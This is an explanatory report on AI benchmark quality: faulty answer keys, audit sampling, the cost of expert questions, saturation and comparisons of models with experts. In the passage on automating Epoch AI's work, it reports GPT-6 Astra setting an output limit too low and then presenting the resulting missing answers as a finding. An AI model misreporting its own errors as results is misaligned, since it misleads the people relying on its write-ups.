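Auditors short of time tend to check only the questions a model was marked wrong on, so they miss cases where the model's answer matched a faulty key. The physics audit worked this way on four of its six benchmarks. Its reviewers did not check the 252 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had earned credit, so the error rates for those benchmarks are minimums.

Physicists checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found 30 faulty. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol earned credit at least once in four attempts on 36 of the 50. Reviewers who checked only the other 14 could have found at most 14 of the 30 faulty questions.

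An audit of failures also pushes scores up, because a second look at a rejected answer can add credit but never remove it. If the auditors study only one model's failures, that model gains most, since faults that hurt only its rivals stay in the test. Epoch AI did something similar but milder in January 2026, when it corrected the wording of a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem and re-ran it only for models that had scored above 10% on that tier. The distortion was probably tiny, because weaker models had little chance of solving the problem and one problem among 48 is worth about two percentage points.

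The way to avoid the bias is to sample from both groups:

1. Run the model once and sort the questions by whether it earned credit.
2. Draw questions at random from each group.
3. Give them to reviewers in mixed order, without the model's answer or its mark.
4. Multiply the error rate in each sample by the size of the group it came from, and add the results.

Suppose a model earns credit on 800 of 1,000 questions. Reviewers find 40 wrong keys in a sample of 100 failed questions and 3 in a sample of 100 credited questions. The estimated total is 0.40 × 200 + 0.03 × 800 = 104 wrong keys, with a 95% range of roughly 75 to 135. An audit of only the 200 failed questions would find about 80 of these and miss the 24 or so among the credited questions.

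Most of the uncertainty comes from the 800 questions that looked fine, because each error found there represents eight. With these numbers, devoting nearly 60% of the reviews to that group would give the most precise estimate for the same effort. This feels wasteful to reviewers because they will find almost no errors there. Auditors who mainly want to repair a test should still start with the failures and use the random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

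The estimated share of faulty labels in a test set can rise sharply with further checking. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Crowd workers checked the flagged images and confirmed errors amounting to 6% of the test set. Experts then reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, and took 67 seconds per image compared with the crowd workers' 5. They found faults in 16% of the unflagged images. Because 89% of the test set was unflagged, this raised the estimated error rate to about 20%. More than half of the faults in the unflagged images were pictures that fitted two labels, so the share of plainly wrong labels is much lower.

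### Do rankings survive?

If every model faces the same key, then under the simple formula a faulty key lowers all their scores by the same proportion and doesn't change their order. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks because they carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while accuracy figures don't. For most of the field's history, rankings were also all that researchers needed. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing one.

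Hardt's evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected images. In one comparison, the top 13 models each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points of accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

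There is also a mathematical argument. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, consider two programs that sort items into two classes, where each label is correct with probability *q*. With only two classes, any wrong answer matches a wrong label. If the errors are independent, then on average:

measured gap = (2q − 1) × true gap

A true lead of 5 points appears as 4 points when 90% of labels are correct, and as 1 point when 60% are correct. Detecting the 1-point lead takes a far larger test. The better program still scores higher on average if the labels on the items only it gets right are at least as accurate as the labels on the items only its rival gets right. Training the worse program on part of the test set can break that condition.

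Dorner and Hardt conclude that someone who wants to know which of two programs is better, and can afford only a fixed number of labels, should label more items once each rather than pay several people to check the same ones. They make an exception for cases in which the items themselves are expensive. Research-level physics questions cost more to obtain than photographs, so the advice doesn't transfer easily to expert benchmarks.

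Corrections to recent expert benchmarks mostly support Hardt. The ranking of models on FrontierMath barely changed, though the physics audit's results are more mixed. This table gives percentage scores before and after correction for GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 | Changed |
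| UGPhysics | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 | Changed |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 | Same |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 | Same |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 | Same |
| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 | Same |

GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first on PHYBench after the audit. The main cause was the marking program, which had scored models partly on how they wrote their algebra. The auditors had also chosen which questions to remove by looking at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures. The new ranking means little, because the top two models are 0.3 points apart on 87 questions.

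The gaps between models' scores are less stable than the models' order. On CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2, and Kimi K3, an open model, went from 8 points ahead of Fable 5 to 1 point behind it.

Northcutt and colleagues found something similar in ImageNet. Removing the errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the mislabelled images alone, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones moved the top model from 1st to 29th and a small network called ResNet-18 from last to 1st. They suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. The method may explain part of the reversal, because they used a closely related network, ResNet-50, to flag errors and propose the new labels, and ResNet-50 came 2nd.

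Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to language models. These models train on huge collections of web text, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing it. Many current rankings also combine dozens of tasks, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

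### Why forecasts need more than a ranking

Choosing a model requires only a ranking, but forecasting when models will make fewer than one mistake in a hundred answers, or fewer mistakes than the people grading them, requires knowing their actual error rate. Errors in the answer key do the most harm to this kind of forecast.

Suppose a model's true error rate halves every year, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, its measured error rate goes from 28% to 19%, 14.5% and about 12%. The measured rate falls by about a third in the first year but only about a sixth in the third. Anyone extrapolating from the scores would conclude that progress was slowing, even though the true error rate was still halving every year.

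A forecaster who knows *e*, the share of wrong keys, can recover the true accuracy by dividing the score by 1 − *e*, but needs a precise value of *e* when scores are high. Suppose *e* is between 5% and 14.5%. A measured score of 45% then corresponds to a true accuracy of 47% to 53%, which is precise enough for most purposes. A score of 85.5% corresponds to anything from 90% to 100%, so the model could be wrong on a tenth of the questions or on none.

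FrontierMath may have produced a false plateau of this kind. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch AI argued that less than 70% were within reach of the models available then. It later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers, leaving 57% unchanged, the same share that the models had solved. The match could be a coincidence, because models can earn credit on a flawed problem. But Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 alone scored 87% on the corrected version, an increase due partly to a better model and partly to a better answer key.

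Comparisons between models and people can also mislead, because the experts who take a test may share the mistakes of the experts who wrote it. In the earlier example, 10% of the key's answers are wrong. Experts who correctly answer 90% of the soundly keyed questions, and share the key's mistake on half of the miskeyed ones, would score 81 + 5 = 86%. The model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 85.5%, so it appears slightly worse than the experts, even though their true accuracy is at most 86%.

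## What does it cost to write and check a hard enough question?

A single benchmark question can cost from a fraction of a cent to $7,500. Cheap questions come from old exams, news articles or AI models, while expensive ones are new problems that a strong model can't solve and that very few specialists could write. Evaluators need a steady supply of expensive questions to keep measuring the best models, because models eventually solve each batch and some questions in every batch turn out to be faulty.

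### What benchmark makers paid

Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes for questions for Humanity's Last Exam: $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions therefore earned no prize money, and the prizes averaged about $7 for each of the 70,000 attempts. Most contributors probably took part for authorship or interest, so the prize total is a poor guide to what the same work would cost at normal wages.

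The first round of review took roughly 650 to 3,250 hours. About 13,000 questions proved too hard for the models, and each received one to three reviews of roughly three to five minutes. The total works out to 16 to 78 minutes for each public question, not counting a second round of review.

FrontierMath's problems cost far more. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, mathematicians earned $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. The FrontierMath announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues gives no fee for the earlier problems but discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them. Recruitment advertisements reportedly offered writers $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality.

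Many other recent benchmarks bought easier work:

- **New questions:** Writers for *ELAIPBench* (2025) wrote questions about AI research papers.
- **Existing questions:** Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, collected questions from exams.
- **Checking:** Experts checked answers for *MRMR* (2025), a test of document search, and revised or evaluated legal questions for *KoBLEX* (2025). People also checked *SATA-BENCH* (2025), in which a multiple-choice question can have several right answers.
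- **AI-written questions:** Models wrote the questions for *OKBench* (2025), which covers the day's news, and *FinInteract* (2026), which covers ambiguous financial queries.

| Benchmark | Date | Writing or collecting | Reviewing | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2024 | $300–$1,000 per problem, reportedly | – | Review, repair |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues) | January 2025 | Prizes only, $500,000 in total | 3–5 minutes per review | Reviewers' pay, audits, repair |
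| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (Scientific American) | Spring 2025 | $7,500 per problem | – | Review, repair |
| *SATA-BENCH* | June 2025 | – | $1,302 for a check of wording, then at least $35 an hour to check answers | Writing, hours spent on answers |
| *KoBLEX* | September 2025 | AI drafts | About $0.94 per item | Cost of drafts |
| *ELAIPBench* | October 2025 | 30 yuan (about $4) per question, before bonuses | Part of a total of about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) | Separate cost of review |
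| *MRMR* | October 2025 | About $1.17 to annotate a question | About $0.47 | Cost of the original questions |
| *OKBench* | November 2025 | $0.001 in AI fees | $0.0007 in AI fees | Human checks |
| *FinInteract* | September 2026 | $0.31 in AI fees per accepted question, including AI checks | – | Human checks on 10–20% of questions |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | November 2026 | $0.50–$0.70 per question, before bonuses | – | Review |

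The cost of solving a question is never listed separately, because the writer usually supplies the answer for the same fee. The cost of correcting questions is missing too. For example, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections but not their cost.

These few prices don't establish a trend, because they are for different kinds of work and aren't directly comparable, and the cheapest and most expensive questions date from the same year. They do show that difficult questions are expensive. New expert-written questions that a strong model gets wrong cost far more than old exam questions in every benchmark here that has them.

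Hourly rates vary widely with the kind of work. *MRMR* paid annotators $7 an hour, which it compared to a teaching assistant's pay, while *KoBLEX* paid legal experts about $30. Epoch AI offered a benchmark's lead mathematician $200,000 a year, or about $100 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, in the job advertisement *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* (Effective Altruism New Zealand). An oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour. An average of these rates would mean little, because hiring more low-paid annotators can't replace an oncologist's expertise.

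### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks, and it costs extra because someone has to do the work from scratch. In March 2025 Epoch AI held a contest to measure how well mathematicians do on FrontierMath. Epoch AI promised each participant $150 for 4.5 hours of problem-solving and offered $10,000 in prizes for the top performers, according to its *FrontierMath competition* page. A $70,000 grant from Open Philanthropy paid for the contest and further testing of models, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*.

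The contest was cheap because it was short. FrontierMath problems typically take a specialist hours or days, so 4.5 hours is enough to measure what people can do on a few of them under time pressure. If a specialist instead spent two eight-hour days on each of 300 problems at $100 an hour, one attempt at every problem would cost $480,000, more than the writers' fees.

The professionals in GDPval took an average of 404 minutes per task. At that pace, one attempt at each of 220 tasks would take about 1,480 hours and cost about $148,000 at the same assumed rate of $100 an hour.

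The cost of a human baseline rises in proportion to the length of the task, and for very long tasks researchers may guess instead. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, models must rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's lead developer, said on an Epoch AI podcast that the hardest task models could definitely do would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. He called this estimate extremely speculative and said no data supported it. At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks of one engineer's time would cost $12,000, and researchers would learn little from a single attempt about how much engineers differ.

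The cost of timing people on long tasks matters for any forecast based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. If researchers can't afford to time people on the longest tasks, the time horizons of the most recent models depend on estimates of how long those tasks take.

### Filtering against current models

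Makers of hard benchmarks often run each candidate question on current models before they accept it. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question with an exact answer only if every model tested got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

About 19% of attempts passed this filter, and about 19% of those became public questions, or 3.6% of all attempts. The true acceptance rate is somewhat higher because some questions went into a private set.

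If the cost of writing a candidate question stays fixed, the cost of each survivor, a question that models fail to solve, is that amount divided by the survival rate. When models solve 80% of candidates, writers need five for every survivor. At 90% they need ten, and at 95% they need twenty. The cost per survivor therefore doubles each time models halve their failure rate.

Questions with wrong answer keys also get past the filter, which raises the cost further. If 5 of 100 candidates have wrong keys and models solve 95% of the rest, only about half of the surviving questions are sound, so each sound question costs about twice as much as the survival rate suggests.

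Writers can target models' known weaknesses. If any of three models solved a question written for *ELAIPBench*, its writer had to make it harder instead of discarding it. Revision means fewer questions are discarded, but it takes time, and a question aimed at one model's weakness may not be hard for the next model.

Over a weekend in May 2025, thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley to finish FrontierMath's Tier 4 by writing problems that they could solve but o4-mini could not. Scientific American reports that the number theorist Ken Ono posed what he considered a good doctoral-level open problem, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. After two days the group had found ten such problems that met the criteria, or six mathematician-days per problem. Assuming eight-hour days and $100 an hour, the labour cost $4,800 per problem, the same order of magnitude as the $7,500 fee.

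When a benchmark's maker pays only for successful problems, writers go unpaid for the ones that fail. The maker's costs then look stable for a while as models improve, until writers ask for more money or give up.

The filter also lets through some questions that models can nearly solve, because a model may fail once and succeed on the next try. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, one of the models in their filter, scored 2.7% on the finished exam. The newer o3-mini, which was not in the filter, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, so the exam had already lost some of its value as a test before most researchers could use it.

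### Cost per useful month

An expensive question can still be good value if it remains hard for years. One way to combine price and lifespan is:

cost per useful month = (writing + review cost) / (survival rate × months until saturation)

Suppose that writing and reviewing a candidate question costs $100. Suppose also that an older benchmark keeps half its candidates and lasts 24 months, while a newer one keeps 3.6%, as Humanity's Last Exam did, and lasts 12 months. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, estimates that GPQA lasted about 24 months.

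- **Older:** 100 / (0.5 × 24) = about $8 per question per month
- **Newer:** 100 / (0.036 × 12) = about $231 per question per month

The cost is 28 times as high, although nobody's pay has changed. Only the 24 months and the 3.6% come from real benchmarks, so this example illustrates how the formula works and is not an estimate of what happened.

FrontierMath allows a more realistic comparison, because the same organisation bought both sets of problems in the same subject. The comparison uses the top reported fees, $1,000 for Tiers 1 to 3 and $7,500 for Tier 4. These fees cover only accepted problems, so the survival rate is 1 for both sets, and dividing by a lower rate would count the failures twice. Tiers 1 to 3 lasted about 19 months, if their useful life ran from the announcement in November 2024 to June 2026, when Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version. The comparison uses 19 months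 for Tier 4 as well, because its eventual lifespan is uncertain.

- **Tiers 1 to 3:** 1,000 / 19 = about $53 per problem per month
- **Tier 4:** 7,500 / 19 = about $395 per problem per month

Tier 4 would have to last nearly 12 years to match the earlier problems on this measure. Neither figure includes review costs. Epoch AI designed Tier 4 to be harder, so the added difficulty accounts for at least as much of the gap as any rise in prices over time.

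At these fees, the cost of the whole test rose much less, from about $15,800 per useful month for 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 to about $19,700 for 50 problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI kept the cost down by buying fewer problems, but a smaller test is less precise. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 300 problems and 7 points with 50.

### Which benchmarks last longer

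The number of months until saturation is the hardest part of the formula to predict. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, examined 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision and found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation. They also found that many never came into wide use, and a benchmark that nobody uses has no useful months, however hard its questions are.

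Akhtar and colleagues looked for properties that predict which benchmarks last longer. They started with benchmarks named in 61 reports that AI developers published between 2022 and November 2025, dropped those without clear scoring or up-to-date results, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60. A regression then related those properties to the study's saturation index.

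Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant instead of saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not near the benchmark's ceiling. However, their index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a high index value can mean either condition. LiveBench, which is updated regularly, scored 0.99 out of 1 on the index, although the best models had reached only about 79% on the benchmark itself.

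Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a modest difference that is not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. More questions mean less uncertainty, so the same gap between models yields a lower index.

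Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. Open-ended answers didn't reliably help either.

Some evidence suggests that expert curation slows saturation. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, had resisted saturation for years. But the types of curation differed significantly in age, which makes it hard to separate the effect of curation from that of age. Expert-made benchmarks can also saturate. The study classes MATH-500 as expert-made and gives it a saturation index of 0.92, and by the same formula, the scores it lists for GPQA also indicate high saturation. Experts may just write harder questions, which models take longer to answer correctly.

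The study also covers leaderboards at only one point in time, so it can't show how many months longer a benchmark would separate the leading models if its maker paid an expert. Researchers could estimate this with a survival analysis if they recorded the month in which each benchmark stopped separating the leading models and included the benchmarks that still do.

### Does AI help lower the cost?

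AI models already write some questions almost for free. *OKBench* generated and checked 2,350 questions about the previous day's news for $4.21. In *FinInteract*, only about 11% of candidate passages led to an accepted question, but each rejected passage cost 2 cents, so the rejections added little to the cost.

These methods work because the source contains the answer. A model that reads a news article can write a question about it that an equally capable model couldn't answer without reading the article. This doesn't extend to research mathematics, where a model that can't solve a problem usually can't write a trustworthy answer key for it.

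At Epoch AI, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubled the speed at which he developed benchmarks, but noted that people estimate such effects badly. Burnham said the main bottleneck for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems, was thinking of problems, and that models' suggestions hadn't impressed him. If ideas take half the time and AI doubles the speed of everything else, the whole job takes three-quarters as long. Doubling the speed of the whole job would offset only one halving of the share of questions that survive filtering by models. To keep the effort per surviving question level, AI help would have to improve as fast as the models that filter the questions.

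Choosing tasks that nobody has to solve in advance is a more promising way to cut costs. For Open Problems, a mathematician writes a program that can recognise a correct solution, such as an object with certain rare properties. The benchmark then needs no answer key, and no expert has to read every attempt. Mathematicians' pay is still the main cost, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, because writing the problems and programs takes so much work. Authors' fees depend mostly on how complex the checking program is, according to a call for problems on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown.

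These problems have drawbacks for measuring models' ability. Epoch AI removes each one once a person or a model solves it, so it can't be reused. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the program could check, and nothing can be learned about a model's ability from its failure on one of those.

MirrorCode avoids the cost of an answer key in a different way, because the original program produces the correct output. Choosing larger programs makes the tasks harder. Running the test is expensive instead, since a model may process a billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on one of the hardest tasks. Models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

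Money is unlikely to limit a leading AI company. Fifty Tier 4 problems at $7,500 each come to $375,000, a tiny part of a development budget in the tens of billions of dollars. A university group would struggle to pay that, and neither the company nor the university can quickly find more people able to write such problems. A benchmark that takes six months to build may be too easy by the time it is finished. Burnham recommends releasing a few of the hardest questions first and abandoning the project if models solve them.

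## Where do models already match or beat the experts?

Models now outscore individual experts on several well-known sets of hard questions, and professionals often prefer a model's work on short office tasks. People still do better on longer jobs that require gathering the material and deciding what matters. The result of each comparison depends on how much time the experts had, what they could look up and what they stood to gain.

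### Questions with an answer key

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model to pass an expert baseline on GPQA. OpenAI had recruited people with doctorates to answer GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. They scored about 70%, and o1 scored about 77%. OpenAI's announcement did not include the experts' time limit or pay.

OpenAI's o1 still scored below the specialists who had originally checked GPQA. They earned bonuses for correct answers and averaged about 81% on the same subset. That average overstates their ability, since the Diamond questions were chosen largely because these specialists had answered them correctly. Three months after o1, OpenAI's o3 scored about 88%, above both groups.

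The Virology Capabilities Test gave its experts a fairer chance by matching the questions to each virologist's specialities. The biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners released it in April 2025, with 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The virologists could search the internet but still averaged just 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they were given.

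The marking makes this gap look wider than it is. Each question lists several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and someone has the same chance of judging each one correctly, a score of 22.1% means judging about 74% of the statements correctly, since 0.74⁵ is about 0.22. A score of 43.8% means judging about 85% correctly. A virologist who judges three in four statements correctly knows a lot, and could be useful for grading single claims despite getting most of the questions wrong.

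Low expert scores also mean the answer key has little independent support. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents tests of a newer AI model. But if other specialists match the key only 22% of the time, their answers can't confirm it. The model's score is slightly better evidence, because a random guess on a question with five statements would match the key about once in 32 tries. A model could still share the question writers' mistakes.

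The same report covers only the 107 questions that need no image, out of 279 in the version its developers used, and it warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test. The virologists' 22.1% is therefore not a like-for-like baseline for that result, because it comes from a different set of questions.

Time limits usually favour the model. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath contest, teams of four or five people with internet access had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. That left them little time for each problem, while OpenAI's o4-mini could answer in minutes. The model solved 22% of the problems and the average team solved 19%, a gap of less than one problem. Together, the teams solved 35% of the problems, so their combined knowledge still exceeded the model's.

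### Office work

GDPval extends the comparison to work without an answer key, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Its tasks, about 1,300 in all, cover nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP, as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported. They come from the work of professionals with 14 years' experience on average, according to Patwardhan and colleagues.

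At the launch in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures count a tie as a success, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100%.

The professionals who compared the outputs agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them almost as often, 66% of the time. If graders split their verdicts evenly between the model and the person, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the professionals' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.42.

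This disagreement affects the win rate. Suppose there are no ties, and each grader independently picks the better output with probability *p*. Two graders then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 71% gives a *p* of about 0.82. If *t* is the share of tasks on which the model's output is really better, the measured win rate is:

measured win rate = p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

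Near 50%, the graders' mistakes almost cancel out, so the launch result of 47.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 46%. Further from 50%, the mistakes move the measured rate more, always toward 50%. A measured rate of 70.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 82%, and a model that was better on every task would get a measured rate of only 82%.

GPT-5.4's 83.0% is slightly above that ceiling, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for the newer results. Ties may explain the excess, since they count in the model's favour. Graders may also agree more often when one output is clearly better, so grading may have become easier as models pulled ahead of people. Or graders may share a preference for something superficial, such as polished formatting, and so make the same mistakes. OpenAI could help distinguish these explanations by publishing the number of ties and the graders' agreement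 for each new model.

A high win rate is also weak evidence that a model can do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that GDPval's tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so they expect progress on it to accompany real usefulness but not the full automation of a profession.

The Remote Labor Index shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Its projects are real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture and video animation. Its human evaluators also compare an AI's work with a paid professional's, and the main measure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. In 2025 the best AI agent reached 2.5%, when models were close to parity on GDPval. Newer models complete substantially more of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

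### Medical answers

In HealthBench, OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve on its models' answers. It asked physicians to write the best possible replies to conversations from the benchmark. Some worked without AI, some started from answers by OpenAI's September 2024 models, and others started from answers by its April 2025 models. OpenAI then scored all the replies against the physician-written rubrics.

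Physicians working without AI scored far below the models. Physicians who edited the models' 2024 answers improved them on average, but those who edited answers from about seven months later, in 2025, did not.

The rubrics probably favoured the models. Models write long answers that cover many of the listed items, while a busy doctor may write three sentences. A physician who shortens a model's answer for a worried patient may lose points for everything they cut.

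Physicians' disagreements over individual verdicts are unlikely to explain the result because they mostly average out, unlike a preference for thoroughness built into the rubrics.

The editing result is more worrying for grading than the unaided scores, because an editor has to notice a fault before fixing it. The 2025 answers may have had few faults to find. Physicians may also have missed faults, or fixed ones that no criterion covered. OpenAI could have distinguished these cases by planting known errors in some answers and counting how many the physicians corrected.

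### Business cases

In business analysis, models score highly when their answers are compared with an expert's solution, but graders can disagree widely about how good an answer is. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) took 615 questions from 238 teaching cases. A typical question is whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with colleagues. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and an AI judge marked the models' answers against it.

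Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, and GPT-5.4 met 87.2%. These scores measure how much of an instructor's solution the models reproduce. They can't show whether models beat people, because nobody gave the same questions to students or consultants. A model earns no extra credit for a better idea than the instructor's, and it loses none for a false statement that no criterion mentions.

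Three people with experience of grading business cases checked the automatic marking. Each read the question and the instructor's solution, wrote a checklist, and marked a model's answer before seeing the automatic checklist or score. All three marked the same ten answers, which gives 30 pairs of scores. The two scores were within ten percentage points of each other in only 14 of the 30 pairs (46.7%). The three graders' scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

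The graders used different checklists, so these gaps may reflect different ideas of what makes a good answer, different readings of the same answer, or both. The checklists averaged 10.7 items, and two graders' lists for the same question differed in length by 3.6 items on average. Patel and colleagues could have separated the two causes if each grader had also marked the answers with the other two checklists.

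The AI judge's scores fell within ten points of a human grader's in 40% of comparisons, two fewer pairs out of 30 than when the graders were compared with one another. This difference is too small to rank the judge below a human grader. But human graders often disagree on work like this, so matching their level of agreement is an easy standard to meet.

Noisy marks on single answers can still produce a stable ranking. Patel and colleagues had three AI judges mark all the answers from three models. The judges ranked the models identically on only 35% of questions, but all three produced the same overall order. The graders who disagreed widely on ten answers might also agree on an overall ranking if they marked several hundred, though that would be expensive.

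The benchmark may be close to the limit of what its checklists can measure. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0%, slightly less than Sonnet 4.6, a much smaller model. All three main models missed the same 6.2% of the criteria. Those criteria may require analysis that current models can't do, or they may reflect one instructor's preferences. An outside expert would have to read them to find out.

### Where models still fall short

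Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff and graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

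In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

An earlier round in October tested six models on 11 tasks, according to Epoch AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a model's score is the share of rubric items it meets, and that only a model scoring 100% could be handed the task. The best models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

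Some of the failures were easy to see. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a graph too crowded to communicate much, while a staff designer made a clean one. Others were well hidden. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up could have believed this, because catching the mistake required checking how the experiment was set up.

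No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the list will always consist of tasks they fail. The number of tasks removed each year would then be a better measure of progress than the pass rate.

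Models also struggle with long projects where information is scattered. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the criteria. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 50.9% of the business-case questions, where each case is given in one tidy document. The checklists also differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the messier material.

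### When results decide the winner

Graders' tastes matter much less when the work produces a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used such results to compare 20 models with 24 experts on designing AI research experiments. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist manipulative requests, has a numerical goal. The person or model being tested proposes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The person or model then decides what to try next. Everyone gets at most 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within 120 hours of real time. A program scores the final submission on hidden data.

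Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently each researcher used the computing time:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches after 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So the model is probably better than the experts at this task, but its lead could be small.

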